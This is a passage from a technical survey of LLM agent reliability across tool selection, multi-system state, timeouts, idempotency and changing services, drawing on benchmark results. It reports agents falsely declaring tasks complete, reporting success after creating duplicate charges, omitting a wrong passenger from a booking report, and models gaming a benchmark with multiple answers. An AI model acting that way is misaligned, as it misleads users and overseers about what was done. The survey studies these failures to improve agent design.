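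Benchmark results are consistent with this but do not isolate the cause. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents research tasks in several fields. The agents made markedly more selection errors in the two settings with the most tools, finance (29 tools) and a mixed setting (all 77). Yet 500 unrelated tools did no harm in Zheng and colleagues' gateway experiment. Similarity between the tools in *InfoMosaic-Bench* could explain the difference, but so could its older models or harder tasks.

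Specialised tools did not reliably help in that benchmark. Compared with web search alone, they raised GPT-5's accuracy by 10.0 points on video tasks and 7.4 on map tasks, but lowered it by 9.7 on medical ones. Its overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 38.2% to 38.6%.

Tools can also interfere with each other through the size of their results. Half of the tools that Microsoft managed to call returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one averaged 557,766, and 16 returned more than 128,000. One result of that size can leave no room in the context for other tools' results. A harness can shorten a result or split it into pages before passing it to the model, but the detail the agent needs may then be missing.

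### Filling in the parameters

A tool's parameter list specifies which fields exist and what type of value each takes, but it often omits the conventions for filling them in. In Anthropic's example, a tool for creating support tickets has a "due_date" field that accepts any text. The definition does not show whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", whether a user's identifier looks like "12345" or "USR-12345", or when to fill in the optional contact details. Adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's internal tests.

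Agents probably make more parameter errors when tools have more parameters. Du and colleagues found more incorrect calls in domains whose tools had more parameters, and attributed 22.4% of all failures to choosing or using tools incorrectly. Microsoft found one tool whose parameters were nested 20 levels deep.

An agent can often correct a badly formatted value if the server reports the problem clearly, but many servers do not. Microsoft collected 5,983 results that servers had not flagged as errors, and GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of them as describing an error in their text. One academic search tool replied "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs", which is little help to an agent trying to correct its request.

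A server can accept a wrong value if it is in the right format. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search among 511 tools and take details from photographs and screenshots. Even the best model succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. Capable models were limited mainly by how well they read the images, and 53% of failures came from extracting the wrong information in an otherwise correct workflow. For example, an agent that misreads a date on an event poster can find the right calendar tool, call it correctly and create an event on the wrong day.

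### Tasks that need several tools

He and colleagues also varied how many tools a task needed, from three to more than ten. As tasks needed more tools, every model called exactly the right set less often, with the steepest drop between three and five tools. They describe the step from short to medium-length tasks as the main bottleneck.

A constant error rate would produce the same pattern. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each tool right, it gets all of them right on 73% of three-tool tasks, 59% of five-tool tasks and 48% of seven-tool tasks. The drop from three to five tools is larger than the drop from five to seven, even though every tool is equally hard. The sharp drop in performance of o4-mini and Kimi K2 beyond seven tools fits this explanation less well, and suggests that longer tasks caused those models additional difficulty.

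The measure is also strict. An agent that calls all the needed tools and one unnecessary one fails to match the expected set, even if its answer is correct. He et al. found that such extra calls were a common failure. One agent, asked about Zurich's airport, also requested the codes of every airport in the world.

Chaining tools, so that one tool's output becomes the next one's input, made less difference than the number of tools. On direct requests, Claude 4 called the right tools on 84.6% of tasks with independent calls and 81.9% of tasks with chained calls. GPT-5 mini dropped further, from 81.7% to 69.3%, and Kimi K2 did not drop. The independent and chained calls were tested on different tasks, so chaining may not be the only cause of these gaps.

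The benchmarks by He and colleagues and by Du and colleagues date from 2025, so they cover models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but nothing released after that year. Researchers have since tested newer models on parts of the problem. Repantis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Li and colleagues used it alongside GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. Current agents probably succeed more often than agents did in the 2025 benchmarks. But neither newer experiment varied the number of tools a task needs, so it is unknown how steeply success now falls with each additional tool.

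### Dividing a capability into tools

A developer can often offer the same capability as one general tool or several specific ones. An airline, for example, could have a single "manage_booking" tool with a parameter for the action, or separate tools for finding, cancelling and creating bookings. The single tool gives the agent fewer tools to choose from, but its parameters are harder to fill in.

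Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, compared six interfaces for agents that fix software bugs. The simplest gave the agent only a command line. Others added tools for searching, viewing and editing files, or a search tool that accepts plain-language questions. Another replaced the command line with the ability to write and run Python programs. All six allowed roughly the same actions. Three models each attempted 65 tasks ten times with each interface, for a total of 11,700 runs.

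Each model's success rate was similar across the arrangements, but its consistency changed. Adding specific tools raised pass^9, the probability that nine attempts at the same task all succeed, from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model. Xu and colleagues think the tools helped by preventing malformed commands and broken edits. Pass^9 also rose from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 26.6% to 28.0% for Kimi K2.5. With 65 tasks, a gain of three points is only about two tasks, so the benefit for the stronger models is uncertain. The stronger models also used more tokens when they split into several calls what they would otherwise have done in one command.

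The plain-language search tool led agents to over 11% more of the relevant files, but also to more irrelevant ones. It hardly changed the variety of their final solutions. Writing Python cut the number of steps by 41.6% and token use by 56.3%, because one program can replace many calls. On pass^9, a measure of consistency, Sonnet 4.5 did as well with Python as with the command line, but Qwen3Coder-30B's score fell from 2.0% with the command line to 0.2% with Python.

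Anthropic found a similar saving outside software repair. To check which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets, an agent that makes one call at a time must fetch 20 sets of expenses and read more than 2,000 items. An agent that writes a program can make the same calls, add up the results in code and read only the names of those who overspent. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, writing programs cut average token use by 37%, and accuracy on an internal retrieval test rose from 25.6% to 28.5%.

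## State spread across several systems

Suppose a customer buys a kettle and a toaster from an online shop, sends the kettle back, and emails to ask for a refund. If the shop kept all its records in one database, a single tool could refund the kettle, return it to stock and send a confirmation. Many shops instead use separate systems for billing, the warehouse and email, so an agent has to look up facts in each system and make each change separately.

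### Where a refund can go wrong

| Step | Difficulty | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the kettle has arrived | Only the warehouse system shows this, and neither the email nor the refund tool mentions it | Refunding a kettle that the customer still has |
| Find the payment | The email gives an order number, but the billing service uses payment numbers | Refunding a different payment |
| Set the amount | The warehouse system lists the kettle at $40, but the billing service shows that the customer paid $34 | Refunding $40 |
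| Return the kettle to stock | The agent can issue refunds but can only read stock records | Stopping here, or trying to get around the restriction |
| Confirm by email | The email system has no record of the refund | Confirming a refund that did not go through |

Each system can check a request only against its own records. The warehouse system will reject a stock change from an agent that lacks permission, and the agent will see the error. But the billing service has no record of whether the kettle has arrived, so it will accept the refund either way. It will also accept a refund of $40 instead of $34, because the payment included a toaster. These errors are the most dangerous because every call appears to succeed.

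Spreading state across several systems also makes a failed task more likely to be left half done. In a single database, a developer can group changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Separate services usually can't share a transaction. If a refund needs five changes and each independently fails 5% of the time, all five will fail in fewer than one in a million refunds. Nearly every failed refund will therefore leave some records changed and others not.

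### The ComplexMCP benchmark

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026, ICML) tests agents on 47 tasks in seven simulated applications that store state. The applications cover messaging, shopping, flights, share trading, news, weather and basic system functions such as the clock. They have more than 150 tools, many of which work only after the agent has called another tool. About 150 more tools, such as calculators and unit converters, store no state. The hardest tasks need over 30 different tools and 60 calls, and the requests never name a tool.

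A number called a seed determines what each application contains at the start and which calls fail during the run. Reusing a seed gives every model the same contacts, shopping basket and failures. A new seed changes the people and their permissions, so an agent can't rely on a memorised answer.

In one task, the user wanted to sell all their shares, bet against Apple stock, receive a news link by message, and fly from Zurich to Warsaw, where a friend would pick them up. Gemini 3 Flash first tried to sell shares without the trading password. The trading application rejected the order with an error about the missing password, so the agent requested it and tried again. After three such rejections, it requested the password before placing the fourth order.

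The agent booked the flight for the wrong passenger, and no error message appeared. The user was Bobby Shaw, whose name was in the messaging application, but the agent bought the ticket for Carl Lee, the only name on the flight application's passenger list. The agent's closing report gave the flight and the price but not the passenger, so the user could easily have missed the mistake. The agent also paid without checking the list of pending bookings. The payment tool pays for everything on that list, which already included an unpaid ticket for Carl Lee on another flight, so the agent probably bought that ticket too.

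In a different flight task, Claude Opus 4 found the passenger list empty. It looked up the user's name and identifier in the messaging application, added the user as a passenger, and booked the right ticket. Two runs by different models can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a plausible wrong record can be worse for an agent than no record.

### Scoring the difference in state

Li, Yang and colleagues score a run by comparing three versions of the stored data: the starting state, the target state and the state the agent left. They ignore values such as timestamps that don't affect whether the result is correct, and count three things:

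- T is the number of values that differ between the starting state and the target, and so have to change.
- M is the number of those values that the agent set correctly.
- M_b is the number of values that should have stayed the same but that the agent changed.

The completion rate and the misbehaviour rate are

R_c = M / T and R_b = M_b / T

and a run succeeds only if R_c = 1 and R_b = 0.

Suppose the kettle refund requires five changes: recording the refund, updating the payment's status, closing the return, raising the stock count and sending the confirmation. The agent makes all five but also marks the toaster as returned. Then T = 5, M = 5 and M_b = 1, so R_c = 1 and R_b = 0.2, and the run fails, although it would pass a check of only the five requested changes.

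The misbehaviour rate has T in the denominator, so one unintended change gives 0.2 in this refund but only 0.01 in the Warsaw task, which required 74 changes. The Warsaw run bought a ticket in the wrong name, yet its scores of R_c = 69/74 and R_b = 1/74 look close to perfect. Neither rate measures how much harm a change does.

A wrong value in a field that had to change lowers R_c but does not raise R_b. If the agent refunds $40 instead of $34, it gets the same score as if it had left that field alone, although the shop has lost $6. The comparison also covers only the final state, so it can miss a change the agent made and then reversed. It also needs a single correct outcome. Li, Yang and colleagues built one into every task, but real work often lacks one.

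### Results and failure patterns

Each model attempted every task three times with all the tool definitions in its context. For comparison, three people with long experience of language-model agents attempted each task once, using the same tools through typed commands and following the same instructions. The table shows results for the people and six of the models. The last column is calculated from the first two, given that every successful run has a completion rate of 100%.

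| | Success rate | Completion rate | Misbehaviour rate | Completion rate in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.6% | 97.7% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 85.8% | 4.4% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 66% |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.6% | 72.1% | 10.9% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 75.5% | 7.4% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.7% | 76.5% | 5.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 24.6% | 1.4% | 7% |

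Most of these models had usually made more than half of the required changes by the time they failed. GPT-5.1 failed far more often, but it made only 7% of the changes in its failed runs. Its low misbehaviour rate therefore doesn't show that it is careful, since an agent that does very little has few chances to change the wrong thing. But its failures might be easier for a shop to deal with, because an employee could start the refund from the beginning instead of working out which parts the agent had finished.

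Gemini 3 Flash's success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points because the test has only 47 tasks. The model completed 26 tasks in each of its three runs, so the paper reports a spread of zero, but that figure measures variation between runs, not the uncertainty from having so few tasks. The 38-point gap between the best model and the people is too large to be due to chance, but many of the gaps between models could be. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do, though the ways in which the agents failed may stay relevant for longer.

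Li, Yang and colleagues found three recurring patterns, including what they call tool retrieval saturation, a decline in performance as irrelevant tools are added. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got markedly worse with more than 300 tools to choose from, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely did not. This agrees with the small effects Zheng and colleagues measured in newer models.

The most common pattern was that agents didn't check the environment and acted as if every application started out empty. In one example, the shopping basket already contained a banana from an earlier session. The agent added the requested items and checked out without looking in the basket, so it bought the banana as well. One extra call to check the basket would have prevented this, but nothing in the request suggested making it.

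Agents also gave up on problems they could have solved. A user asked GPT-5.1 to like a contact's latest post, but the call returned a network error with a suggestion to try again. The agent reported the error and stopped. The reference solution calls a tool that speeds up the network, then likes the post. GPT-5.1 averaged 2.6 valid calls per task, while Gemini 3 Flash and humans each averaged about 10.

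### Finding tools that the request does not mention

The network tool also shows why cross-system tasks are hard for tool search. A search for tools related to "like the latest post" is unlikely to return one that speeds up a network. Li, Yang and colleagues reran two models on the same tasks with different ways of presenting the tools.

| Tools shown to the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
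|---|---|---|
| All of them | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| 30, chosen by one search at the start | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| 60, chosen by one search at the start | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Those found by the agent's own searches | 36.9% | 25.5% |

Letting the agent search for tools as it worked was better than a single search, as He and colleagues also found with indirect requests. But both models still scored more than 16 points lower than when they could see the full list of tools. Li, Yang and colleagues think that an agent without the full list often doesn't realise a prerequisite tool exists, so it never searches for it.

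In Zheng and colleagues' gateway experiment, on-demand discovery lowered GPT-5.4's score by only about 2 points when no tools were added. The difference from ComplexMCP may be due to the newer model, and also to the tasks, which did not have to involve hidden prerequisites. ComplexMCP also used a small, old model to match queries to tools. Still, a team can reduce the risk with little effort by mentioning prerequisites in the descriptions of the tools that depend on them. For example, the team could write in the refund tool's description that the warehouse must first confirm the return, so that an agent that finds the tool also learns about the check.

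### Toolathlon and unfinished work

ComplexMCP's applications are simulated. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a benchmark built mostly from real software, including Google Calendar, the note-taking service Notion and the database service Snowflake. It has 108 tasks, 32 applications and 604 tools. The agent gets only the applications each task needs, but still has 70 tools on average. Two thirds of the tasks start with existing data, such as a full inbox or a course with dozens of students. Each task has its own script to check the result.

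One task is to grade homework that students emailed. The agent has to download each program, run it, and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in Canvas, a course management system. It must use a separate file to match each student to a Canvas identifier. If a student has sent several versions, it must grade the latest. An agent could judge every program correctly and still give a student the wrong grade by using an old version or another student's identifier.

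The instructions are deliberately vague. A user might ask the agent to update the "Week3" sheet of a safety audit without describing the format, so the agent has to work it out from the sheets for the first two weeks. The researchers made sure the applications contain enough information to determine the right answer.

In October 2025 the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on 38.6% of attempts. It completed 51.9% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 20.4% in all three. These results are more than a year old, and newer models very probably do better.

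In the failed runs, agents left tasks partly done in several ways. One task was to find every developer's latest work in a code repository and list it in Notion. Claude Sonnet 4 added 91 rows instead of 116. The long table would have looked plausible to a reader, with no sign that a fifth of it was missing. Another task was to fill in one spreadsheet page for each year of the 1940s. Grok Code Fast 1 finished 1940, told the user that the same steps would work for the other years, and declared the task complete.

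Differences in access caused a further failure. A user wanted to correct the licence information on some dataset pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The agent's Hugging Face tools could read those pages but not change them. The user had pointed to a file with an access token, which the agent could have used from the command line. DeepSeek-V3.1 worked out the right licence but never used the token, so it didn't correct the pages. Using the token would have been fine because the user had offered it. An agent that used any credential it found would also pass this test, but it would be dangerous in a system with tighter rules.

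### APEX-Agents and facts buried in other files

Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, tests agents on professional work in its benchmark APEX-Agents. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, professionals from investment banks, consultancies and law firms spent 5 to 10 days creating each project, then wrote tasks based on its files. Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* page describes the original version as 480 tasks in 33 simulated workplaces, each with more than 160 files on average. Agents can use documents, spreadsheets, email, chat and a calendar, but not web search. A task would take a professional about 1.8 hours.

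A language model grades the agent's work against an expert's list of about four criteria, and the agent has to meet all of them to pass. This suits tasks whose result is a memo or a financial model. But unlike state-difference scoring, it doesn't systematically check for unintended changes. An agent that wrote a perfect memo but overwrote a colleague's spreadsheet could still pass, unless one of the criteria covered the spreadsheet.

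When Vidgen and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark in January, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 24.0%. By November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page showed 84.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 80.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are between 4 and 5 points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

Better models account for only part of this rise, because Mercor changed the test in September. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that some models had been raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. The new version has 240 tasks and gives no credit for such answers. The researchers also added missing facts to the workplaces' emails and files so that every task has one clear answer, which raised scores overall. Even within the new version, the best score rose from 68.6% for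 Claude Fable 5.1 in September to 84.2% in November. These results suggest that work across several applications is not beyond current agents.

Consistency was lower. In September, the most consistent of the top models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts. Bennett and colleagues found that a model might search the project's messages and find the fact it needed in one run, then not look for it in the next.

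Models also differed greatly in how often they searched for information, although the prompt told every agent that the files and messages could contain something useful. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Searching was associated with a gain of 29.7% in Kimi K3's success and 24.3% in Claude Fable 5.1's. Bennett and colleagues measured these gains at the level of individual tasks, so they are less likely to simply reflect easier tasks. But the agents chose when to search, and they may also have been more careful in other ways when they did, so searching may not explain the whole gain.

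As with the banana in the basket, the agent has access to the fact it needs but acts without checking it. The 2026 results show that some recent models still do this often, even when the prompt specifies where to look.

### Separating the number of systems from everything else

None of these three benchmarks shows how much harder a task becomes because its state is in several systems. Their tasks involve several applications, but they also tend to be long, have vague instructions and start with a lot of existing data. Li, Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that need several applications, partly because they expected this to make the work more complex, but they did not compare them with equivalent tasks in a single application.

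Li, Zhao and colleagues sorted the tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns the models took. Success was generally lower in the groups with more turns, but the middle and longest groups were about equally hard, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest. Length alone therefore does not explain the difficulty. They suggest that agents often stopped before they had explored enough of the environment. The number of systems could also contribute, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of vague instructions or messy data.

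A matched comparison could use the kettle refund. In the first version, the billing, warehouse and email tools would use the same order number and show the same price. In the second, the billing service would have its own payment numbers. In the third, the tools would still share the order number, but the two prices would differ. The agent would have the same tools, request and required changes in every version. If the agent needed an extra call to look up a payment number in the second version, the first should include an equivalent call so that both took the same number of calls.

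A further version could divide the tools among three MCP servers without changing any records. This would probably make little difference under flat listing, because the model would see almost the same definitions. If so, the number of systems matters mainly because systems built by different people tend to have different identifiers, prices and permissions. Five systems that share one customer number could then be safer than two that use different ones, and a team estimating a task's risk would learn more from listing these mismatches than from counting systems.

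## Outside services that fail, change or cannot be undone

A team can list mismatched identifiers and permissions before a run because they rarely change. But many agents depend on services that other companies operate, and those can change from one minute to the next. When the shop's agent tries to refund the kettle, the billing service may be down, a colleague may have just issued the same refund, or the provider may have changed the refund tool since last week. Once the agent has emailed the customer, nobody can take the email back.

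### When a tool is unavailable

If a tool stops working, an agent can sometimes do the job another way. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them. Each question has at least two solutions that use different functions. For instance, to list the employees who report to Payam, an agent can call one function that takes the manager's name. It can also look up Payam's employee number with one function, then pass the number to another that lists employees by manager.

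The researchers waited for the agent to call a function that could lead to the right answer, then made that function return an error every time, with a message that it was unavailable and the agent should try a different one. A second solution still worked, so an ideal agent would have performed just as well.

| Model | Correct with nothing disabled | Correct with a function disabled |
|---|---|---|
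| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Every model lost more than a third of its correct answers when a function was disabled. The agents had to search for functions, and in 53% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model, the search never returned the right one. Not all of these failures were due to the disabled function, since Gemini got 28.6% of questions wrong even with nothing disabled, about half its failure rate with a function disabled. Fallbacks that needed several functions were generally no harder than those that needed one, so combining functions was not the main difficulty.

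In another version, the researchers removed the search and put the needed functions in the model's context, along with varying numbers of irrelevant ones. Gemini's failures rose from 211 with 3 functions to 510 with 81. Gemini never used the right function, although the definition was in its context, in 32.7% of the failures with 3 functions, 54.8% with 27 and 54.9% with 81. The number of such failures rose from about 69 with 3 functions to about 280 with 81.

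This effect is much larger than the one Zheng and colleagues found when they added 500 irrelevant tools. The models here are older, and the functions had names like "function_987", so the models could identify them only by their descriptions. With ordinary names and a current model, the effect would probably be smaller.

An agent may also have no fallback. When Wang, Hager and colleagues left only irrelevant functions available, Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying until it ran out of turns.

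Newer models handle simple failures well. In a September 2026 experiment reported in Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, agents completed 99% of tasks in which a request had failed without taking effect. However, they only had to check what had happened and resend the request, so the result doesn't show how well they would find a substitute for a tool that stays down.

### When a request times out

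A timeout is harder to deal with than an error, because the agent doesn't know whether its request took effect. Suppose the agent is charging a customer $40 for a new kettle:

1. The agent asks the billing service to charge the customer's card.
2. The service charges the card and sends a confirmation, but the network loses it.
3. The harness stops waiting and reports a timeout to the agent.
4. The agent assumes that the charge failed and sends the request again.
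5. The service treats this as an order for a second kettle and charges another $40.

An idempotency key prevents the second charge. It is a label, such as "order-1047-payment", that makes a repeated request count only once. In step 2, the service stores the key with the result of the charge. In step 5, it already has the key, so it returns the stored result without charging the card again. If the first request had never arrived, the key would be new, and the retry would charge the card.

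This works only if the service supports keys, still has the key on file, and receives the same key with both requests. If the agent makes up a new key for the retry, the service will charge the card again. A real order for a second kettle needs its own key, or the service will ignore it.

Without a key, an agent can check the list of payments before retrying, but there are three possible explanations for a missing payment. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) uses these explanations to score the agent's decision. The table shows how many charges the customer ends up with.

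| Agent's decision | The request failed | The request is still in progress | The charge went through but isn't listed yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a retry with the original key gives the right result in every case. An agent that retries without that key may still get the right result by luck, so a test that checks only the result can pass an agent that made an unsafe decision.

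Li measured how often agents create duplicates, using six simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software releases. Nine models attempted the same tasks with the same faults, and a record of every action that took effect showed what had really happened. In the original setup, only billing and one social network accepted keys. These are the results for the six strongest models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5:

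| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

These models nearly always checked before retrying. This solves the first problem but not the second, because the agent checks while the original request is still in progress and finds nothing. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request still created a duplicate. With no fault, the agents created no duplicates. The rates apply only to runs with the fault, so the overall risk also depends on how often a real service has such faults.

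*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking before each retry and describes the risk that remains without keys as a small window. Li's results suggest that the window is small only if services rarely finish a request late.

Li also proves that checking alone can't remove the risk unless there is a known limit on how late a request can take effect. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within ten minutes when a request is lost, so it must retry within that time. If the request is instead delayed by much longer than ten minutes, the agent sees the same things during those ten minutes. It therefore retries, and both the retry and the original request eventually take effect.

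Waiting works well if the delay has a short, known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking reached the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When keys were available on every request that needed one, agents got 92% of runs right in under a minute.

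Making keys available cut duplicates from 28% to 4% across all the faults in that comparison. With no other change to the setup, agents attached keys in 98% of runs. When they reused the original key after a delayed request, none of the 432 retries created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry.

A weaker model can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of GPT-5.6 a valid key and sometimes showed them a second, invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered safely in all 40 trials without the invalid key and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called that key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". The other two versions, Sol and Terra, never picked the invalid key. All three ran with reasoning off, on four kinds of task, so the result shows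 that wording can matter but not how often it does in practice.

The harness can make things worse by automatically retrying requests that time out, before the model sees the timeout. In Li's experiment, every action happened exactly once in 72% of runs without these automatic retries and in 50% with them. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for connecting agents, has a safer default. Software may repeat a request that only reads data, but if a request that changes something times out, the software must check the status of the original request before retrying.

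Surprisingly, agents created fewer duplicates on services that offered no way to check (13%) than on those with an up-to-date list (28%). Agents that couldn't check usually asked a human operator, who in this simulation could always find out what had happened, whereas agents with a list trusted it before the delayed request appeared there.

Users can't rely on agents to report these mistakes. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

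### Data that changes during a run

An agent acts on what it last read, which may no longer be true. It might check that one kettle is left in stock, spend a minute writing to the customer, and then sell a kettle that someone else has just bought. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents by changing a record between their check and their action. It cites an earlier benchmark in which acting on out-of-date information was a dominant cause of failure.

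A service can prevent some of these errors with conditional writes. The agent's request includes the version of the record it read, and the service rejects the request if the record has changed since. This check covers only that record, so it wouldn't help if the agent based its decision on an email that was later corrected.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, tests agents on a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools, where messages arrive and the clock runs while the model is thinking. Its 800 tasks fall into five groups. In one Adaptability task, the user is meeting a friend to view a property, and the agent must update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. In one Time task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab and must order it if nobody answers within three minutes. A checker compares every change the agent makes with the expected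 changes, but does not limit how much it reads.

The Gaia2 Leaderboard has no entry newer than September 2025, so it is a poor guide to current models. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for training and testing agents, reports newer scores for Claude Sonnet 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

| Group | GPT-5 (high effort), 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
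| Execution (making a series of changes) | 69.2% | 57.9% | 81.9% |
| Search (finding information) | 79.6% | 59.8% | 92.5% |
| Adaptability | 40.4% | 38.1% | 37.5% |
| Time | 0.0% | 8.1% | 28.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5 is much better than the older models at finding information and making changes, but it scores no better at adapting to events. With 160 tasks in the group, its Adaptability score has a standard error of about 4 points, so a small improvement could have gone undetected.

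The harness may also be limiting the agent's performance on Adaptability tasks. These tasks require the agent to keep working after its first message to the user, so if the harness ends the run there, the agent will fail whichever model it uses. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), revisions to a harness reduced the number of Adaptability tasks GPT-5.6 Sol passed from 8 of 20 to none.

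Froger and colleagues isolated the effect of thinking time by stopping the clock while the model generated its response. GPT-5's score on the Time group rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore work out what to do in about a third of these tasks, but not quickly enough. More reasoning usually helps an agent, but the environment has longer to change while the agent reasons.

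Agents don't complete even tasks without surprises every time. *No Reset* (2026) ran the Execution group five times with each of three models. GPT-5.4 completed 89.5% of the tasks at least once but only 47.4% in all five attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 92.6% at least once and 67.4% in all five.

### Tools that change between runs

A provider can rename a tool's parameters, change its units or alter its results without telling the agent's operator. *Agent Skills Under Change* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment API that changes both the name and the unit of the amount. If the agent uses the old name, the service will probably reject the request, and the agent can correct it. But if only the unit changes, from cents to dollars, an agent that sends 3400 for a $34 refund will request $3,400.

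An agent may notice the change if it reads the current definition before each call, but it may miss the change if it relies on a saved skill, which is a written procedure from earlier work. Saved facts can also go out of date. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) explains that a memory search still returns an old note because it matches the agent's query, even if the data behind the note has changed.

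*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real tools change by sending the same test requests to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven of the tools began giving different responses even though the researchers had fixed the software versions, perhaps because a server can depend on data or services that change separately. The sample is small, and some of the seven changes may have been harmless.

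In another test, a tool was replaced with one that had the same description but returned altered results. Without protection, an agent received wrong data in 15 of 16 tasks. Comparing each tool's responses with saved ones before use cut this to 9, but the agent's measured success rate stayed the same, so an operator who watched only that rate would have missed both the problem and the improvement. The method can't detect a change that none of its test requests triggers.

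Updating a skill can break parts that used to work. Yuan and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Plus maintain four skills through 16 changes each. When the model rewrote the whole skill every time, the result was correct after 56 of the 64 changes. All eight failures came from a single mistake that carried over into later versions and into a saved copy meant for recovery. A system that edited only the affected parts, tested each edit and restored verified copies was correct all 64 times. These tests checked the skills' contents, so they don't show how many user tasks the mistake would have spoiled.

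### Effects that cannot be undone

Whether a mistake can be undone depends mainly on the service. If an agent deletes a file, one storage service may keep it in a bin for 30 days, while another may erase it immediately. An email service may let the agent save a draft for someone to approve, or may only let it send messages. A team can look up these differences before running the agent.

Some actions are only partly reversible. The shop can refund a duplicate charge, but the customer may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. Li therefore counts a duplicate charge as a failure even if the agent later refunds it.

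Li found no sign that agents check more thoroughly before doing something permanent, as a careful person would. After an ambiguous fault, agents repeated irreversible actions, such as sending an email, without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines what agents' tools can do by classifying 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

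| What the tool does | Share of tools | Share weighted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses or plans | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Changes something outside the agent | 36.0% | 64.8% |

About a third of the tools can change something, and their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to nearly two thirds. A team that counts its tools without separating these from the read-only ones will therefore learn little about how much harm a failure could do.

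The download counts are only a rough guide to usage. They cover 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and measure installations, not calls, so they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. A language model did the classification, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 81% of the time.

The study also doesn't show how many of these changes are permanent. Most tools that take actions support medium-stakes work such as editing files, which is often easy to reverse, but some can transfer money. Stein links several real incidents to tools that could take irreversible actions. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, make up 14.3% of all tools and 45.4% of downloads. They are especially hard to classify because the same click tool can open a menu or confirm a payment.

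### What fixed mock responses leave out

Developers often test agents with mocks, which are stand-ins that return a prepared response to each call. Mocks are cheap and safe, and they make runs easy to compare. But a mock with fixed responses hides most of the problems above:

- It always answers, so the agent never has to decide what to do about a timeout.
- It stores nothing, so a second charge returns the same confirmation as the first and leaves no duplicate for the test to find.
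- Its data can't change between the agent's check and its action.
- It keeps the tool's old behaviour after the real provider has changed it.

An agent that retries every failed request could therefore pass all its tests and then charge real customers twice.

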